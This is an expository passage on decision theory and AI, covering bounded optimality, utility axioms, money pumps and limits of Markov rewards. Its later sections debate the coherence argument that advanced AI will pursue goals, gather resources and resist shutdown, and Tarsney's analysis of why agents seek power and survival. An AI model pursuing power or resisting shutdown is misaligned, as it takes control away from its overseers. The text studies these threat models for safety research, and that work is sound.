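Bounded optimality changes the definition of intelligence because it no longer requires each action to be the best one. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. Telling a machine to take the best action doesn't help if it cannot calculate what that action is. One can still ask how to configure the machine so that it does as well as possible on average. The medium program will send many letters to the wrong bin, but it is still optimal by this standard if every alternative loses more.

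This answers the charge of impossibility, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must be as good as any other. But for chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best one. A critic can fairly say that they have moved an impossible calculation from the machine to its designer, who also has limited time.

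Moving the calculation to the designer still helps, because the designer can do it once for millions of letters, before any arrive, whereas a metalevel rational sorter would have to deliberate on every letter. The designer can also use learning. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for suitable kinds of program, a sorter built from learned components will probably score within a small margin of the best possible one, given enough examples.

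They also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would make the program as good as any other program on the original machine, at least in sufficiently complex environments. In their example, the designer does not know the deadline and runs programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence gives an answer at least as good as the best sequence would give on the original machine, whenever it is interrupted. Under this standard, the designer has to find a good kind of program, which is much easier than finding the single best one.

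Bounded optimality leaves the choice of numbers entirely to the designer. The designer has to decide how bad a misdirected letter is compared with a rejected one, just as someone had to set the vacuum robot's penalty for moving. The designer also needs probabilities for the environments and arrival times. A program that is optimal for March may be a poor choice for December, and the formula accounts for this only if **E** includes December.

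### Satisficing and human shortcuts

Herbert Simon had raised the problem of limited thinking time in economics decades earlier. He proposed that people often satisfice, meaning they search until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. A sorter could do the same by running its programs from quickest to slowest until one meets an aspiration level for accuracy. With a level of 0.4, it would stop after the medium program and score 0.25, the highest score that any sequence of the three programs can achieve. With a level of 0.1, it would stop after the quick program and score 0.16.

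Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes many real decisions, but object that it is not a general method for designing agents. Somebody has to set the aspiration level, and finding the best level is another optimisation problem. A defender of Simon could reply that people without the time to optimise can raise the level when good options are plentiful and lower it when they are scarce, and that this may work well enough without proof that it is optimal. In some settings, Russell and Subramanian's own all-purpose program needs an aspiration level to determine when it should stop.

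Psychologists later applied bounded optimality to human errors. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues call their approach resource-rational analysis. They specify a task, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes. They then derive the best strategy under those limits and compare it with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from an arbitrary starting number tend to end up too close to that number. Stopping early can be the best policy when each adjustment takes effort, although it would look irrational if thinking took no effort.

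Russell welcomes such explanations but says that one can find them "if you make enough assumptions". With enough freedom to choose the penalties for time and error, a theorist could make almost any mistake look optimal. The explanation is convincing when researchers measure those penalties separately, or when it predicts that people will adjust further as time becomes less scarce or accuracy more valuable.

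Active inference, an idea from neuroscience, is a different response to limited computation. Levine (2026) describes it in *Math for AI Safety* as an alternative to modelling agents as utility maximisers, and calls that model's assumption of unbounded computation a "serious drawback". In active inference, the agent keeps its beliefs within a simple family of probability distributions and picks the member closest to what Bayes's rule would give. Its goal is also a probability distribution, over the observations it would like to receive. For example, an agent whose goal distribution centres on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

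The agent also gives extra value to observations it expects to be informative. This takes less computation than working out in full how the information might later be useful. Levine shows that without that extra value, the agent maximises the expectation of a particular utility function. Active inference therefore keeps much of the older account of rational action, and it does not guarantee that a given simplification is the best use of a given machine.

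### Intelligence as learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can get high performance on almost any fixed task with enough hand-written rules or training data, so performance alone is weak evidence of a system's intelligence.

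Legg and Hutter had considered a similar view, the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They argued that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and solving it eventually may take only trying every option, so intelligence lies in adapting quickly. Quick learners do score higher on their measure because they collect more reward, but the measure doesn't account for what an agent knew at the start. Leike and Hutter point out that a lookup table of AIXI's actions can score as close to AIXI as one likes if it covers enough opening steps. The table learns nothing, and by Chollet's definition its score would reflect its built-in knowledge.

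Suppose a post office has two sorting programs with the same speed and accuracy. One learned to read addresses from a thousand letters and the other from ten million. They are equally good by the standard of bounded optimality, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. The difference will matter if the post office starts receiving letters in an unfamiliar script. A defender of the performance view can add unfamiliar scripts to the set of environments, and then the quick learner will score higher. But a program preloaded with every script would score higher still, and Chollet would not count that as intelligence.

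The program with every script is the better purchase for a post office that only wants its letters sorted. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle a task nobody prepared it for. It still needs a performance measure for each task, because we must decide what counts as sorting letters well before we can measure how efficiently a program learned to do it.

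## A trader choosing between lotteries, and when preferences amount to a utility function

Someone had to supply the vacuum robot's points and the mail sorter's scores before anyone could say which program was best. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead started from an agent's preferences, without numbers, and worked out when numbers would describe those preferences exactly.

A trader deals in coffee (A), tea (B) and salt (C). She prefers coffee to tea and tea to salt. She often has to buy a ship's cargo before she knows what is in the hold, so she also needs preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a cargo she is sure of counts as a lottery in which that cargo has a probability of 1.

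We write L ≽ M if the trader ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M. If M ≽ L also holds, she is indifferent between them, written L ~ M. If L ≽ M holds but M ≽ L does not, she strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. The lottery *p*L + (1 − *p*)N gives her L with probability *p* and N otherwise.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the axioms in a form close to this:

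1. Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The trader can compare any two lotteries, even if she only finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Independence: for any N and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M exactly when *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves their order unchanged.
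4. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some *p* from 0 to 1 for which *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ~ M. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

Suppose the trader prefers coffee to tea and can choose between two coins with the same weighting. On heads, she gets coffee with the first coin and tea with the second. On tails, she gets salt with either. The independence axiom requires her to prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting. According to Bowling and colleagues, this axiom made people sceptical of the original result.

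The trader would violate continuity if the worst outcome were her death instead of a hold full of salt, and she refused to accept any chance of dying, however small, to get coffee rather than tea. No value of *p* would then make her indifferent. Few people have such preferences, since most accept a small risk of death for minor gains, such as when they cross a road to buy coffee.

The theorem holds that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that

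L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, and L(ω) is its probability under lottery L. Preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy all the axioms.

### Where the tea's 0.7 comes from

To build the trader's utility function, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, because the theorem leaves us free to choose two of the numbers. We then ask her what chance of coffee, with salt otherwise, would be exactly as good as tea. If she says 70%, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

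These numbers also determine choices that nobody has asked her about. Suppose a ship carries coffee with probability 0.3, tea with probability 0.5 and salt with probability 0.2. Independence lets us replace the tea with the gamble she finds equally good, a 0.7 chance of coffee and a 0.3 chance of salt. Her total chance of coffee is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, which is less than 0.7, so she would rather have tea for certain. The main idea of the theorem's proof is that we can reduce any lottery over the three cargoes to a single chance of coffee in this way, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

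Only the function's scale and zero point are arbitrary. We can replace *u* with *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, without changing any of her choices. If we multiply by 50 and subtract 10, coffee gets 40, tea 25 and salt −10. The uncertain ship is now worth 22.5, still less than tea. Squaring the numbers would change some of her choices, as it did in Russell and Song's example.

Saying that coffee is 1.6 times as good as tea is therefore meaningless, because the ratio changes with the zero point. Ratios of differences stay the same, so the step from salt to tea is 7/3 times the step from tea to coffee on both scales. Bowling and colleagues show how to express such comparisons as preferences between lotteries, without mentioning utility. Here the comparison becomes the trader's original statement of indifference, 0.7A + 0.3C ~ B.

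Newell's complaint about utility functions applies here too, since the numbers summarise the trader's preferences without explaining them. Still, only three numbers are needed to summarise preferences over infinitely many lotteries. Turning such preferences into rewards that arrive step by step requires a fifth axiom, about how preferences behave over time.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose another trader prefers coffee to tea, tea to salt, and salt to coffee. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give coffee a higher number than tea, tea a higher number than salt, and salt a higher number than coffee.

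The trader holds a cargo of coffee and will pay £1 for any swap she prefers. A dealer offers her salt for her coffee, then tea for the salt, then coffee for the tea. She accepts each time and ends up with her original coffee and £3 less. The dealer can repeat this cycle, called a money pump, until she runs out of money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version with an apple, a pear and a quince, and adds that if money buys fruit, the victim has in effect given away fruit for nothing.

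The argument depends on what the trader cares about. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Like the trader, she ends up where she began with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the visit. The dealer has exploited the trader only if the trader cares which cargo she ends up with and gets nothing from the swaps themselves.

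### The Allais choices

In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In this version, the prize depends on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Q | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| R | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
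| S | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer P to Q, because P makes them rich for certain. They also prefer S to R, because both are long shots and S has a much bigger prize. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million. If they prefer P to Q, then

u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, so 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅

If they prefer S to R, then

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.89u₀ + 0.11u₁, so 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁

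These two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Bernoulli's idea that extra money matters less to the rich does not remove the contradiction, because it only restricts which utilities we can use.

P and Q pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do R and S. Independence implies that those tickets should make no difference to either choice. On the remaining tickets, P is identical to R, and Q is identical to S.

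A dealer can sometimes take money from someone who makes the common choices. Suppose she holds R and pays £1 to swap it for S. The dealer then draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is above 11. If it is, she gets nothing either way and has wasted £1. If it is not, she has a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million, and the dealer offers to swap that for a certain £1 million if she pays another £1. If she likes certainty enough to accept, she ends up with what R would have given her, minus £2. She could avoid the loss by planning at the start to refuse the second swap and then keeping to the plan.

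We can also defend the common choices by describing the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than getting nothing from a long shot. Suppose we count the first case as a separate outcome with a utility of −0.2, and set u₀ = 0, u₁ = 0.9 and u₅ = 1. P is then worth 0.9 and Q 0.899, while R is worth 0.099 and S 0.1, so the common choices fit a utility function. This may be a fair description of how people feel. But if we can split an outcome in two whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

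### An improvement that settles nothing

Suppose the first trader has to choose between moving to Lisbon to run an office and staying near her parents. She has no preference between them. Her employer then adds £100 to the Lisbon offer. She prefers the new offer to the old one, but still does not prefer it to staying.

If she had been indifferent between the two options, adding £100 to one would have made her prefer it, because options with equal utility stop being equal as soon as one improves. The £100 did not settle her choice, so she neither prefers one of the original options nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness. She will still end up in one place or the other, but having to choose does not make her indifferent.

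Bowling and colleagues distinguish in the same way between being equally happy with an apple or a banana and having no preference between justice and mercy. They note that Robert Aumann developed a version of the axioms without completeness in 1962. We can describe the trader's missing preference by giving each option two numbers, one for money and one for family. She prefers one option to another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. She therefore prefers Lisbon with £100 to Lisbon without it, but doesn't prefer either to staying. Newell's princess may have lacked a preference between the lady and the tiger in the same way.

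### The coherence argument about advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued that sufficiently capable machines will look like expected-utility maximisers because other machines throw away things they value. This is a coherence argument. Written out as a case for worrying about AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
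2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Their choices will therefore fit a utility function.
4. Systems whose choices fit a utility function pursue goals in the ordinary sense, so they tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.
5. If their goals differ from ours, such systems will be dangerous.

Levine gives a reason to believe the second premise. A trader who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what they started with gets poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something, even if nobody designed them to.

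The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects the fourth because he thinks a system can fit a utility function without pursuing goals. Ronny Fernandez and Grace accept part of Shah's objection but still see a connection between coherence and goals.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

In 2023 Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for the first premise and argued that none of them supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences have a utility function, not about sure losses. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but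 it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Shah replied that it is easy to prove a theorem that starts from sure losses. If an agent can name the price it would pay for any swap, and no series of swaps can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it falls well short of establishing a utility function. As Shah acknowledged, the theorem also assumes completeness, because an agent that can price every swap has no gaps in its preferences.

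The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so much of his case depends on whether a money pump can exploit the trader who cannot decide about Lisbon.

Suppose she has accepted Lisbon with £100. Her employer offers to let her stay near her parents instead, and she agrees, since she does not prefer Lisbon with £100 to staying. He then offers her Lisbon without the £100, and she agrees again, since she does not prefer staying to Lisbon, so she has lost £100 and gained nothing. But unlike the trader with cyclic preferences, she could have refused either offer without acting against her preferences.

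Thornley's rule is that she should not choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down Lisbon with £100, so she refuses Lisbon without the money and stays near her parents.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces her to take something she likes less than another option in front of her, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. She would have turned down X only if at least one of them was no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule tells her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y, but then Z would be worse than X too, and she would not have turned down X.

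Gustafsson would object that the past should not matter, because whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, and Lisbon with £100 is no longer one of them. Thornley replies that the argument about AI depends on predicting what advanced systems will do. A system with gaps in its preferences has a good reason to take its past into account, he says, because the rule prevents sure losses and has no downside. This is a good reply, although the system must remember what it has turned down.

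The trader also has to know which offers are coming. If an offer takes her by surprise, every remaining option may be worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley attributes this to her ignorance, not her preferences. Surprises can also hurt someone with complete preferences, so they do not show that the gaps in her preferences are the problem.

A third objection is that following the rule may gradually fill the gaps in the trader's preferences. Once she has turned down Lisbon with £100, she acts as if staying were better than Lisbon without the £100. After enough offers, she might be hard to tell apart from someone with complete preferences. But if the first offer had been different, she might have acted as if Lisbon were better, so a single utility function might not describe what she would do in both cases.

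The details of the rule affect what the trader can get. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Suppose the trader has Lisbon without the £100, and can get the £100 only by first agreeing to stay near her parents. Under his rule she refuses that first trade, because she doesn't strictly prefer staying to Lisbon, and so she never gets the £100.

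Thornley seems right that an agent can avoid sure losses without a utility function. He has not shown that training will produce systems that have gaps in their preferences and follow his rule, but the first premise fails if such systems are possible.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's objection would still apply if every advanced AI system satisfied all four axioms. He points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Take any policy, and let

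U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

An agent scores 1 for each step that follows the policy and 0 for any other step. The trader who pays to go round in a circle scores 3 for her three swaps, which is the maximum, because she would score at most 2 if she refused one. Shah's own example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but it does not gather resources or resist being unplugged. Such utility functions take the defence of the Allais choices to its limit by treating every history as a separate outcome.

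Shah thinks people may well build AI systems that pursue goals, and sees good arguments for expecting this, so he does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. But those arguments are about how people build AI, and the axioms alone do not establish that it will be dangerous.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was talking about agents that already care about results. Coherence then governs how such an agent must weigh one result against another, and the twitching robot is irrelevant. Training may also make a system care about results. If developers score a trading program on the cargo and cash it holds at the end of the day, paying £3 to get its own coffee back scores worse than doing nothing. Training will tend to remove that behaviour, even though someone could write a utility function that favours it.

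This reply is reasonable, but it concedes Shah's logical point. The fourth premise now depends on an extra assumption about what the system cares about, and evidence for that assumption has to come from how developers train the system and what it learns.

### Fernandez on prediction, and Grace on pressure

Fernandez accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He thinks the useful question is whether treating a system as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. It often is for a chess program, because asking which move would win is much easier than working through the code. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts just as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the best twitch, and the first program is much shorter. Shah's function *U* does not help with prediction either, because we have to know the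 policy before we can write *U* down.

Shah objects that this definition depends on how much the observer knows. Some of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but that is no reason to fear that laptops will take over. Fernandez answers that a system can pursue goals without being dangerous, as a mouse does, and that the danger grows with how good the system is at achieving them. He also offers a definition that does not depend on the observer, based on whether the shortest program that predicts the system models it as a maximiser. As with AIXI's weights, the length of that program depends on the programming language. A more practical problem is that we would need to know a lot about a new AI system's behaviour to find such a program, and by then we could probably check directly for dangerous behaviour.

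Grace argues that Shah has shown only that coherence makes no behaviour impossible, and that it could still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also points out that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside.

In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. The program might have wanted exactly this series of deals, but if it wants gym access and money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program and its makers then have a reason to change it, and competitors without the flaw have an advantage.

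She compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace expects such changes to make a system pursue its goals more effectively, because its goals will probably change little and it will waste less. Suppose a program is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire or start valuing its own past choices for their own sake.

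Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, a system could correct itself only if it could notice the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to care, wanted to avoid the loss, and could change its own preferences. Grace notes that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais problem. But she adds that this may not tell us much about computers, which have sometimes done quickly what took evolution a very long time.

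Critics reply that Grace needs a way to identify a system's preferences apart from its behaviour. In a footnote, she suggests that something inside the system may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in many circumstances. But this still depends partly on behaviour, so Shah's objection may return. We can ask each partner of the couple in the car where they want to go. It is much less clear what to look for in a neural network, although researchers have tried to measure the preferences of language models.

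### What expected-utility maximisation implies about power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shows why the dispute matters. He models an expected-utility maximiser whose goals we know nothing about by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

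Suppose a trading program can apply for a licence to ship coffee, tea or salt, or for a licence to ship only tea or salt. It ranks the three cargoes at random, with no ties. With probability 1/3, it ranks coffee first and chooses the wider licence. Otherwise the licences are equally good, and it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing the wider licence is therefore 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is always more likely to choose it. If the better position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it. Survival is usually valuable for the same reason, because an agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything.

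However, we often cannot say which of two positions gives an agent more power. Suppose one position lets the program rule out any one cargo and gives it each of the others with probability 1/2. The other lets it raise any one cargo's probability to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. If the program assigns utility 1 to two cargoes and 0 to the third, its expected utility is 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. If it assigns utility 1 to one cargo and 0 to the others, its expected utility is 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

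His results are more useful for predicting what an agent would do if it had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would find such power attractive, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up too much to seek power. The results are much less informative about a world in which many powerful agents keep one another in check.

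Shah's objection is weaker here than it may seem. If the program cares about whole histories, shipping tea under the wide licence and shipping it under the narrow one are different outcomes. That makes five outcomes, three of them under the wide licence, so if each is equally likely to be the program's favourite, it still chooses the wide licence three times in five. The twitching robot's utility function is possible, but a random agent is unlikely to have it. But nobody has shown that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones, and Tarsney does not claim that they do.

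Thornley's objection matters more, because Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the coherence argument for it. The trader with a gap between Lisbon and staying near her parents will not pay £1 to move from one to the other. An AI system with gaps of this kind might similarly not try to control which of two futures comes about. But gaps do not make a system safe, because it may still prefer more resources, just as the trader prefers more money if she can spend it on both her career and her family.

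### Two owners with different tastes

If a trader's preferences are consistent, the axioms let us describe them with a utility function, but they don't determine what she should prefer. She can satisfy the axioms if she prefers salt to tea and tea to coffee, or even if she wants all three ships to sink.

They also do not determine how a machine should serve two people who disagree. Suppose two owners share a trading program. One has the first trader's utilities. The other likes salt best and coffee least, and finds tea as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of salt and an 80% chance of coffee. If we add their utilities, the result depends on the scale we choose for the second owner.

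| Cargo | First owner | Second owner | Sum | Sum with the second owner's scale doubled | Sum with the second owner's scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tea | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Salt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Coffee and salt tie on the original scale. Salt wins if we double the second owner's numbers, and coffee wins if we halve them. All three scales describe the second owner's preferences equally well, so the program cannot choose a cargo by adding utilities until someone decides how much each owner's preferences should count.

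## A two-state task that no simple reward expresses, and the limits of the reward hypothesis

The trader's utility function scores whole outcomes, such as a hold full of tea. To train a reinforcement learning agent, someone has to break what they want into rewards for single steps, and it is not obvious that they always can.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues explain why this matters by combining it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

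### Two claims about reward

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a different claim. It suggests that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness might need enough language to predict a mess from what people say, and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

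The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while the 2021 claim is about which abilities an agent develops in pursuing a reward. Either could be true without the other. For example, an agent rewarded only for gathering nuts might become very intelligent in a complex enough forest, even if no reward might capture what we mean by a just society.

Silver and colleagues accept that one can get almost any behaviour, such as grammatical sentences, by rewarding it directly. They make the stronger claim that the abilities appear as by-products of many different simple rewards. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program whose reward was 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings in Go and learned to play safe when ahead, though its reward specified neither. But Go is a small world with a built-in score, and the step from there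 to general intelligence is, as they say, a conjecture.

An article on the technology site TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it lacks specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward cannot explain language, perception or learning. The charge of vagueness has some force. If we can always name a reward that an ability serves, the claim rules nothing out. Shah found the same problem with utility functions over histories. The stronger version makes a prediction that we could test by training an agent on a simple reward in a rich environment and seeing which abilities it develops.

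### Iron and calcium

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current state, the action it takes there and perhaps the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found a task with two states and two actions that no Markov reward can express. The agent has to take a different action in each state.

Suppose a dispenser gives a patient one tablet every morning and one every evening. Each time it can give iron (*a*) or calcium (*b*), and evening follows morning whichever it gives. The patient needs one of each every day, in either order. If we write the morning tablet first, the acceptable policies are *ab* and *ba*, and the unacceptable ones are *aa* and *bb*.

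Let r(m, *a*) be the reward for giving iron in the morning, r(e, *b*) the reward for giving calcium in the evening, and so on. The four policies earn these totals each day:

V(*ab*) = r(m, *a*) + r(e, *b*)

V(*ba*) = r(m, *b*) + r(e, *a*)

V(*aa*) = r(m, *a*) + r(e, *a*)

V(*bb*) = r(m, *b*) + r(e, *b*)

The first two lines add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the last two. Therefore

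V(*ab*) + V(*ba*) = V(*aa*) + V(*bb*)

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks each evening reward by the same factor in every line.

A designer might instead reward only one of the acceptable orders. With a reward of 1 for iron in the morning, 1 for calcium in the evening and 0 otherwise, *ab* earns 2, *aa* and *bb* earn 1 each, and *ba* earns 0. The dispenser learns *ab*, which is fine for the patient, but the reward gives the lowest score to *ba*, which is just as good for her. This matters if the dispenser runs out of iron one morning, gives calcium instead, and is restocked at noon. Calcium still earns more than iron that evening, so the patient gets calcium twice.

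### How many tasks have this problem?

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (particular sequences of states and actions). They prove that for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. The two-state example is enough to prove all three cases.

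*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives a general reason. A Markov reward makes certain actions optimal in each state, and any policy that picks only those actions is optimal. If *ab* and *ba* are both optimal, then either tablet is optimal in the morning and either is optimal in the evening, so *aa* and *bb* are optimal as well. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction", or make an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy, because if the mix is optimal then so is always playing rock.

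In a shorter account with the same title as their paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that has to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position alone.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the dispenser is not an isolated case, but the experiment tells us little about how often a real designer would run into the problem, because people do not choose tasks by drawing policies at random.

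Some of the failures came from a strict standard that requires all acceptable policies to tie for first place. Suppose the patient can have anything except calcium twice. A reward of 1 for each iron tablet gives *aa* a score of 2, *ab* and *ba* a score of 1, and *bb* a score of 0, so every acceptable policy scores higher than the unacceptable one. But no Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies tie above *bb*, because the equation above would force *bb* to tie with them. The original task fails even if acceptable policies only have to score higher than unacceptable ones.

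Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that takes an environment and a task and either finds a Markov reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. They tried it on a grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot tries to reach a flag without entering a fire and slips sideways 35% of the time. The task was to follow either of two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire or directly past it and rely on slipping to make progress. A learner given the procedure's reward quickly found one of these policies, while a learner given the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire settled on a slightly different policy.

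The procedure requires the environment to be known. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know where Bob will be working before she can write down what she wants, which is a problem if she is building a machine to sell and doesn't know where it will be used.

### Letting the reward remember

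The dispenser's problem goes away if its reward can depend on the morning's tablet. Each evening, the designer gives a reward of 1 if the tablet differs from the morning's and 0 if it is the same, so *ab* and *ba* get 1 a day and *aa* and *bb* get 0. After a morning without iron, a dispenser that remembers what it gave will give iron in the evening.

This reward is not Markov if the only states are morning and evening. But the designer can split evening into two states, evening after iron and evening after calcium, so that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with showing that a simple way of constructing states removes the counterexample. An earlier planning paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, gives an algorithm that constructs such states for a broad class of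 rewards that depend on the past.

A defender of Sutton can therefore say that the designer left something out of the description of the world. That seems right, since Sutton's hypothesis does not mention the Markov property. The dispenser needs to remember only one tablet, which is easy to add, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of the memory. If a reward depended on the last 20 tablets in an arbitrary way, the agent might have to tell apart 2^20 histories, more than a million, and learn separately what to do after each. Abel and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards.

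### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues object to the two-state example for a different reason. If a goal is a list of acceptable policies, someone has already worked out what the agent should do, so the agent needs little intelligence. They prefer to define a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The environment then determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to find a policy that leads to good ones. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always produces the preferred lottery over histories.

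If these preferences satisfy the trader's four axioms, there is a utility function *u* over histories, and the change in utility at each step can serve as the reward. But computing this reward may require a record of everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

Let *t* be a single step, and let A and B be two lotteries over what might come after it. Write *t*A for A with the step *t* put in front. For each step there must be a number γ from 0 to 1 such that, for every A and B,

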